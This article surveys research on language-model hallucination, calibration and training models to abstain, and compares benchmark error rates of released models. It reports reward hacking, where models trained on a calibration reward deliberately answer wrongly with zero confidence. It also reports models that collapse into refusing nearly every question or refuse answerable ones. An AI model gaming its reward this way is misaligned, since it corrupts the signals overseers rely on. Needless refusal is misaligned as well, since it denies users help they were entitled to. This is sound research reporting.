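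On much harder problems, a model's confidence can be far too high and still help predict which problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved math problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). It solved 3 of the 8 problems with forecasts in the eighties and 2 of the 42 with forecasts in the fifties. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

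That figure is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. The study also concerns whether a model can find a proof, not whether it has learned a fact. Still, the study distinguishes between two faults. A developer can scale down forecasts that are uniformly too high, but scaling can't help rank right answers above wrong ones when all of them have the same 98% forecast.

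### How much of the error a model could report

None of these studies measures what share of a current assistant's everyday errors come with a detectable sign of doubt. In the experiment with the added passages, 60% to 90% of the errors fell below the certainty cut-off, but so did many correct answers, and the errors were provoked in fairly small models.

Because of that overlap, the example model, with 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, would have to withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose its signal has an AUROC of 0.79, like semantic entropy in the 2024 tests, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To withhold 10 wrong answers, it would also have to withhold about 8 right ones. To withhold 18, it would have to withhold about 33 right ones, more than half of them. That would leave 27 right answers and 2 wrong ones, reducing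 the error rate among the answers it gives from 25% to 7%.

So a fair amount of error looks like ignorance that a model could report, although some newer models state very high confidence whether they are right or wrong. The 0.79 result comes from one method on older models, so better training might improve the signal. Errors that a model makes only under certain wordings are harder to catch, but rewording the question may expose them. If the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it however the question is worded, neither its samples nor its stated confidence will reveal the error, so someone has to check the answer against an outside source.

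## Experiments in training models to withhold doubtful answers

Binary grading rewards guessing, so an obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, mostly on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model in the experiments below has 30 billion, so the results may not apply to leading commercial models.

### When answering is worth the risk

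Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

This is more than 0 only if *q* is above the confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants a threshold of *t* therefore sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.

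The table shows the expected results of three policies for a hypothetical calibrated model given 100 questions. The model is 98% sure of its answer on 50 of them, 70% sure on 30 and 20% sure on the other 20.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers | Points if λ = 1 | Points if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 74 | 26 | 0 | 26% | 48 | −160 |
| Answer above 50% | 70 | 10 | 20 | 12.5% | 60 | −20 |
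| Answer above 90% | 49 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 48 | 40 |

The 90% threshold removes 25 of the 26 errors but loses 25 correct answers. Removing the last error would require a threshold above 98%, at which the model would answer nothing.

Calibration alone is not enough to decide which answers a model should withhold. If a model gave 74% confidence to each of 100 answers and 74 were right, it would be calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

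### Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer

An earlier supervised method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it can't answer, much as Gekhman and colleagues did.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, but they score below average once right answers outnumber wrong ones. The same rewards can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourage it on questions the model often gets right.

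The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The rest of the responses were abstentions. In the version with binary rewards, wrong answers and abstentions both scored −1.

| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
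| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Binary rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

In tests without documents, TruthRL produced 43 percentage points fewer wrong answers than training with binary rewards, and only 6 points fewer right ones. That is a good tradeoff for most uses. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers, falling from 28.6% to 18.6%, a drop of more than a third, while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

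About 40% of the answers the Llama model still gave without documents were wrong, as were 30% of those it gave with documents. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, an answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so even a model that followed this rule perfectly would make some errors.

A fixed penalty also treats all errors alike, however confident the model was. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deducts up to half a point more for a wrong answer if the model gave its words a high probability. It also bases the reward for abstaining on how many of the model's other responses to the same question were right. An abstention earns about 0.44 points if one of them is right and five are wrong, and loses the same amount if five are right and one is wrong.

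Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, giving the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. With Llama 3 8B, 68.7% of the answers given were right, up from 64.6% under TruthRL. But the model also answered fewer questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 20% to 14% and right answers from about 42% to 36%, so the difference between the two shares stayed the same. The gain was clearer with Qwen2.5-7B, which gave fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Across both models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31% smaller than in the untrained versions.

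### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty for wrong answers builds a single confidence threshold into the model, but someone asking trivia questions might accept answers the model is 50% sure of, while a doctor might want 95%. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the question's instructions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to follow such instructions.

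Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they picked a random threshold, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty to match. The model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered. They attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once.

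He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause. After subtracting the group's average score, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group has five wrong answers and five abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers become −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which again gives −1 and +1. The model therefore gets the same training signal whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. The penalty's size can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

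He and colleagues removed the division. A wrong answer at a threshold of 99% would then lose 99 points, and a few such errors could dominate training. They therefore scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds, by an amount that grew as training went on. By the end, a right answer at threshold *t* earned 1 − *t* points and a wrong one lost *t*. The break-even point is still *t*, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better.

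A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called RLEC, did respond to the stated threshold. Averaged over eight tests, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on about 49% at a threshold of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% requested. Changing the threshold in the prompt had almost no effect on models trained with TruthRL or with the method Wu and colleagues tried.

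Results differ widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. The next table covers six of the eight tests for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The shortfall is how far the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the requested level, averaged over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%. Thresholds that the model met count as 0.

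| Test | Subject | Accuracy when always answering | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 94.8% | 0 points |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 27.3% | 0 points |
| HotpotQA | Reading several documents | 66.6% | 0.9 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 47.1% | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience | Difficult factual questions | 20.0% | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 8.3% | 36.8 points |

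The AIME result is impressive because the model can solve only about a quarter of the problems, yet it identifies enough of the ones it can't solve to meet every threshold. On SimpleQA-Verified, it did little better than withholding answers at random. Its shortfall was 36.8 points, compared with the 37.5 it would have had if its answers had been right 8.3% of the time at every threshold. It abstained more often than a model trained in the ordinary way, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

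He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA often come from missing facts, which leaves less room to separate solvable questions from unsolvable ones. But a model that could identify which facts it had learned could still answer the 8% of questions it got right and abstain on the rest. This matters for invented birthdays and dissertation titles, which are errors of the same kind. A model can work through a mathematics problem and notice that it is stuck, but it has no steps to work through when it is missing a date.

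### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. A separate program can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for this in 2025 and called the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If the stated confidence is *c*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² points and a wrong one loses *c*².

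For an answer with probability *q* of being right, the average reward is 2*qc* − *c*². This is highest when *c* equals *q*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The average reward is then *q*², so the model also gains by being right more often. Wu and colleagues derived the same formula by averaging the penalty rule over every threshold from 0 to 1, so the model in effect trains for all the thresholds at once without being given any of them.

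If a model is rewarded only for minimizing the squared gap between its confidence and the result, it can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters under many rewards. On the easy problems in one set of mathematics questions, a 3-billion-parameter model got 95% right when trained for correctness alone, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 right when trained on the squared gap alone.

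A milder mistake is to reward correctness but give twice as much weight to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and whether it was right. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then loses 0.12 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. The deliberately wrong answer scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half. Tan and colleagues tried the double weight on a reading test with some of the source documents removed. Accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, but it hardly changed with the weights that Damani and colleagues chose.

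The responses that Tan and colleagues count as deliberate errors include "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user might welcome on a hard question. But the double weight also reduced accuracy on a second set of mathematics problems to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model had often solved under other rewards. It had no clear effect on a third set. A developer would therefore need to check for this failure on each kind of question.

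Wu and colleagues also trained their 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence. They report that on BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, being able to abstain raised its ratio of right to wrong answers more than it raised GPT-5's. Averaged over all thresholds for abstaining, the gain on a logarithmic scale was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each gain is measured from the model's own ratio without abstaining, so the figures don't show which model gave fewer wrong answers.

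The same model, trained on mathematics, had about as much calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. But a model that gets nearly every question wrong can achieve a similar error by always stating very low confidence, even if it can't tell which of its answers are right.

It is unclear whether stated confidence works better than direct abstention. He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, using a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones at every threshold. RLCR did better on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153, averaged over the tests) and worse on the 30-billion one (0.146 against 0.188). It also stated confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so thresholds of 85% and 90% would produce the same answers.

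### Models that learn to refuse everything

Penalties for wrong answers can also make models abstain too often. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". The break-even column gives the confidence above which answering earns more than abstaining.

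| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | 2B model: right / wrong / abstained | 4B model: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The larger model became steadily more cautious, while the smaller one went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Even under the last set of rewards, the smaller model could have scored higher by answering some questions. When the reward for abstaining was 0, it had still answered 21% of the questions and earned an average of 0.43 points on each, more than the 0.3 points it later received for abstaining. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the drop to zero answers.

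*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. In the earlier example, the model is 98% sure of its answers to 50 of the questions. With a penalty of 9, answering everything loses 160 points, so training starts by lowering the model's general tendency to answer. Because the model uses many of the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer those 50. Answering them would still earn points on average, but reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. By then the model produces almost no answers, so training has little chance to bring the good ones back.

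Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal, because both are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. The collapse is also easy to miss because the average score rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

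The proof requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited set of parameters that control whether the model answers, and abstaining must be a choice the model makes during training. The first condition is fairly common. On the AA-Omniscience index, only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero.

Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in a real model with 1.5 billion parameters, using trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed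 at 100%. The low-accuracy questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the others.

A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and did not begin to answer again for about 6,000 steps. This was a single run, and the researchers had chosen the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also made the model use its first word to choose whether to answer or refuse, and did not test refusals that the model could word freely.

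These results seem to conflict with the success of TruthRL. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met the first condition, especially when the model had documents to help it. But on the test questions without documents, the versions trained to answer everything got well over half wrong. If the training questions were as hard, they would have met the condition. When a model rarely answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any penalty into an effective penalty of 1, so a developer who sets a threshold of 82% gets one of 50%. TruthRL avoids this problem because its penalty is already 1. The same division caused the failure of stated thresholds, according to He and colleagues.

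Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, earning separate rewards for correctness and calibration. A confidence threshold for withholding answers applies only when people use the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These experiments used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's activations, so they don't show that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

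Another repair keeps abstention in training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw the same collapse in a maze game, where a small network could either look for the exit or retreat to a safe square. With a reward of 0.1 for retreating, it stopped retreating. With 0.3 or more, it did nothing else. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

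(1 − *c*) log(probability of success) + *c* log(1 − probability of error),

where *c* is the value of retreating or abstaining. As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to start solving problems again doesn't fade.

Arora and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to abstain on mathematics problems in this way. On AIME, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had solved at most 20.9% of the problems before, so at least a third of its remaining answers were wrong. By contrast, a model following the ordinary threshold rule would answer only when it was more than 80% sure, because this setting gave abstention a value of 0.8. The results are still far better than abstaining at random would produce, and GracefulRL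 solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR did. Arora and colleagues didn't compare GracefulRL with RLEC or with the repair by Che and colleagues.

### Refusing questions that the model could answer

A model can also become too cautious without collapsing. The reward strongly affects this, as the main experiment by Liang and colleagues shows. They trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, on questions with and without answers. On a question with no answer, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On a question with an answer, a correct reply earned 1 point, a wrong reply earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1.

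| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless refusals | Correct refusals of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained without a penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Abstain-R1 also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6% before training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 percentage points higher on the answerable ones, so teaching the model to refuse left it less accurate on those questions than it could have been.

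Abstain-R1's rewards also favour a wrong guess over "I don't know" when a question has an answer. The model therefore learns to recognise flawed questions, such as a request for *x*² + *y* that never defines *y*. The rewards don't encourage it to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned.

Supervised training has often made models withhold too many answers. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, R-Tuning lowered the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without documents from 22.7% to 9.8%. Jha and colleagues used a similar method to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but the model then answered "I don't know" to about 60% of questions, and they think later training could not undo this. Zhang and colleagues also got better results when they skipped this preparatory step.

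Without preparation, however, the 2-billion-parameter model that Jha and colleagues trained on open mathematics problems never learned to abstain. Before training, it had answered "I don't know" to only about 3 in 10,000 problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Preparing the model with supervised training on randomly relabelled questions fixed this, but reduced right answers far more than wrong ones. The model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong with this preparation, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong without it.

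### Unfamiliar kinds of question

Developers can't train a model on every kind of question that users will ask, and caution learned on one kind carries over unevenly to others. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on one set of questions at a time and tested it on the others. They scored each test as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a model trained on HotpotQA scored 5.1, while one trained on the trivia set TriviaQA scored −1.4, meaning that it gave more wrong answers than right ones. On Natural Questions, the model trained on TriviaQA scored 9.7, while one trained on Natural Questions scored 14.4.

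Abstain-R1 shows a similar pattern. Its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points on a test built from the same sources as its training data. It rose by only 10 and 9 points on two tests built from other sources. On one of these, SelfAware, the original model already refused 82% of the questions, so there was less room to improve.

Training a model on a subject doesn't guarantee that it will meet its thresholds there either. RLEC's training data included factual questions from HotpotQA, but those came with documents, while the model had to answer SimpleQA-Verified from memory. Half the training data was mathematics, where the model met its thresholds best. It may have learned to notice when its reasoning or documents were inadequate, but learned little about the limits of its memory.

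### Long answers that mix true and false claims

Nearly all these experiments use questions with one short answer that a program can mark right or wrong. People often ask for longer answers, such as summaries or biographies, and the threshold rule works badly for these. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 statements, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about two-thirds. If one false statement makes the whole answer wrong and the threshold is 75%, the model should withhold the whole answer, even though such answers contain fewer than one false statement on average.

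It would be more useful to mark only the doubtful statements than to withhold the whole answer. Wu and colleagues extended their method to do this. They trained the model to write a full mathematical solution with a confidence for each step, so that a program could highlight the uncertain steps. They had no labels showing which steps were correct, so they inferred this from whether the final answer was right. The ratio of right to wrong improved by 0.183 on their logarithmic scale. This gain was much smaller than the 0.806 they achieved by withholding whole answers, but larger than the 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

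Their shortcut also suits mathematics better than other subjects. One false step usually spoils the final answer to a problem, so the final answer is evidence of whether the steps are correct. A biography has no final answer, and a wrong birth date doesn't make the other statements false. To train a model on biographies, a developer would have to check each statement separately, probably with another language model as the judge. Che and colleagues warn that if the judge sometimes credits hedged text, the reward for honest confidence weakens in proportion.

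## Error rates of released models answering from memory

Nearly all the training experiments used small open models, which had the most trouble recalling isolated facts. Commercial models are much larger, and outsiders can usually judge them only by testing the finished product. AA-Omniscience is especially useful for this because Artificial Analysis asks models from many developers the same questions, without documents or web access, and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers.

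### How the test works

AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and then filter and revise them, and people reviewed the results. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

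Much of the revision removed ambiguity. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several right answers, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program also dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because answering it requires knowledge of one web page rather than of programming.

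Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from several companies and used the results to keep the test difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, where many questions are easy. The selection may also favor later models, since the test was built to be hard for the models of 2025. Outdated knowledge explains few of the errors, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

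The prompt calls for only the answer and encourages abstention, but it doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues had recommended including in the instructions. The prompt therefore gives a model no indication that the net index sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

Another model grades the replies, and its instructions include two borderline examples. If the answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package and the reply is "1.5", the grade is "incorrect", although the reply is more incomplete than false. The other reply admits to not knowing who proposed a thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grade is "not attempted", although Ginet is the right answer. The count of wrong answers therefore includes some that are nearly right but excludes clearly hedged guesses.

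### The lowest hallucination rates over a year

In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues reported it as both 28% and 26% in their launch article, and as 26% in the paper. By April 2026, the lowest rate in the results they keep up to date was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, followed by Command A+ at 14%.

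The latest figures come from version 1.1, a revised set of 3,000 questions described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, replacing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the original paper used. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

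The warning matters because Argon's rate was about 15% on the older version, at its launch, but 4% on version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1's rate changed much less. Its accuracy and net score imply a rate of about 73% on the older version and 69% on version 1.1.

Corrected questions might explain part of Argon's drop. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked as hallucinating, and such cases make up a larger share of recorded hallucinations for a model that makes few real errors. Google may also have changed the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest update to Argon's card to 13 October 2026 but doesn't show what changed.

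On Artificial Analysis's page, Google's Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Google's Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Some press reports mix up the two models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), for example, describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. The article also cites the score of 54 as evidence that even the best models are far from reliable, but a model can score 54 without making any errors if it answers 54% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest.

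Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, so it is at most 46, and its accuracy is at most about 48%. Argon got between 2% and 4% of all questions wrong. Carbon therefore made somewhat more errors than Argon but gave many more right answers. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would still score about 45 and Argon at most about 42.

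### How often the answers themselves were wrong

A low AA hallucination rate does not make a model's answers trustworthy, because the model can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of 2025, at 26%, and answered 16% of the questions correctly. The rate applies to the other 84%, so the model gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

The next table shows the same calculation for other models, using only the older version of the test. Where a model's hallucination rate was missing, the figure is calculated from its accuracy and net score. The last column excludes partially correct answers.

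| Model | Results from | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Wrong among all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 85% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
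| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At launch | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are based on The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reports that the model had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

The error rate among answers fell steadily, for more than one reason. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it guessed about as often when it lacked the answer, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. Argon has lower accuracy than GPT-5.5 and avoided most errors by declining to answer. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the table, but it gave wrong answers to about three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

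Some of the improvement may be an artefact of the test. The questions were chosen to be difficult for earlier models, and the 600 public ones could have been included in the training data of later models. But those 600 are only a tenth of the test, so they can't account for a fall from 56% to 13%.

More reasoning hardly changed the results. In the September listing by Jackson and colleagues, Astra's net score was 44 at the "high" reasoning setting and 43 at the higher "xhigh" setting. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at one setting and 67% at the next. This fits the earlier point that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

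The high percentages in news reports need the same conversion. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a hallucination rate of 91% for a model it also calls the most accurate. If such a model got half the questions right, it would answer about 45% of all questions wrongly, which is still bad but half of what the 91% seems to mean.

### What Argon's caution costs

The comparison between Argon and Astra on the older version shows what a user gives up for fewer errors.

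| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | 7.5% | 19% |
| Abstained or partially correct | 42.5% | 18% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 42.5 | 44 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 27.5 | 6 |

The two models are nearly tied with a penalty of 1, and would tie at a penalty of about 1.1. With a penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, Argon is far ahead.

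Astra gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones, so its additional answers were right only slightly more than half the time. Those answers may be useful to someone who can easily check them, but a lawyer who means to cite them without checking would be better off with Argon, which abstained more often.

Neither model comes close to eliminating errors while staying useful. Argon left about 40% of the test unanswered and still got about one in eight of its answers wrong. The comparison also can't show how many of the unanswered questions Argon would have got right. Argon may have learned fewer of the facts than OpenAI's model, in which case few of its abstentions replaced right answers. To find out, researchers would have to make Argon answer every question and see how many of the additional answers were right.

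These scores may influence what developers build, because they count toward the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. The index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues had asked for penalties of this kind in the evaluations that developers care about most. But the index gives another 10% to a version of Humanity's Last Exam that still rewards only right answers.

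This weighting can also lower a model's score when it learns more, because the AA hallucination rate can rise. Fable 5.1 got about 68% of the version 1.1 questions right and 22% wrong. If its developers taught it the answers to another 1% of the questions, all ones on which it now abstains, the higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its Intelligence Index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, which would subtract 0.11 points. The model would know more and give no more wrong answers, yet score very slightly lower. Penalizing wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

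### A small model with a rate of 1%

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September 2026 listing, at 1%. The next lowest rates were 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B.

A rate of 1% means that 99 out of every 100 replies that weren't correct were abstentions or partially correct answers. Partial credit requires an accurate and nearly complete answer, which a model without the relevant knowledge can seldom give, so nearly all of the 99 must have been abstentions. Some of these may not have been deliberate refusals, because the grading instructions also count an empty reply as an abstention.

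The model's usefulness depends on its accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more, so a model of this size probably got very few of these questions right. If it got 2% right, it would have answered about 1% wrongly and abstained on 97%, and a third of the answers it gave would have been false.

MiniCPM5-1B shows that a released model can have a very low hallucination rate on hard questions by answering almost none of them. This is the trivial way to eliminate hallucinations. It could be a sensible way to build a small model that works with a search engine, though, because each abstention could trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models that know little but have low hallucination rates.

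Few models left so many questions unanswered when the test began. Among the 36 models in the original paper, the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI and Google also publish results from their own tests, which are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch post on 3 September 2026, but the number changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the post.

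| | First version | Later the same day | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

Both models improved in the second version, but Astra's error rate fell by a larger proportion. It was about a third of the older model's rate in the first version and about a fifth in the second.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and how it is run, and that the changes were meant to give the best estimate. That explanation is reasonable for a score of 60%, but a few percentage points are as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be explained by this variation, but the difference between 2% and 4% could be noise. The post also reports the best score at any reasoning setting, so users at other settings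 may see more errors.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation". It doesn't include the number of test items. Without the questions and the scoring rule, nobody outside OpenAI can reconcile the 4.2% with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra. Both figures could be right, since they may come from questions of different difficulty and be percentages of different things.

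According to the newsletter thezvi, Google's safety report on Argon found that hallucination rates fell by more than two-thirds, apparently compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't tell us the actual rate, which could have fallen from 30% to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%. The newsletter also criticises the report for comparing Argon with one older model on some measures and another on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Google's model card still lists hallucinations among Argon's general limitations.

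Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google says Carbon improved on its test for "unsupported claims". Google first released Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, which limited how many outsiders could check this. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, with entries up to 5 November 2026, has none for Carbon.

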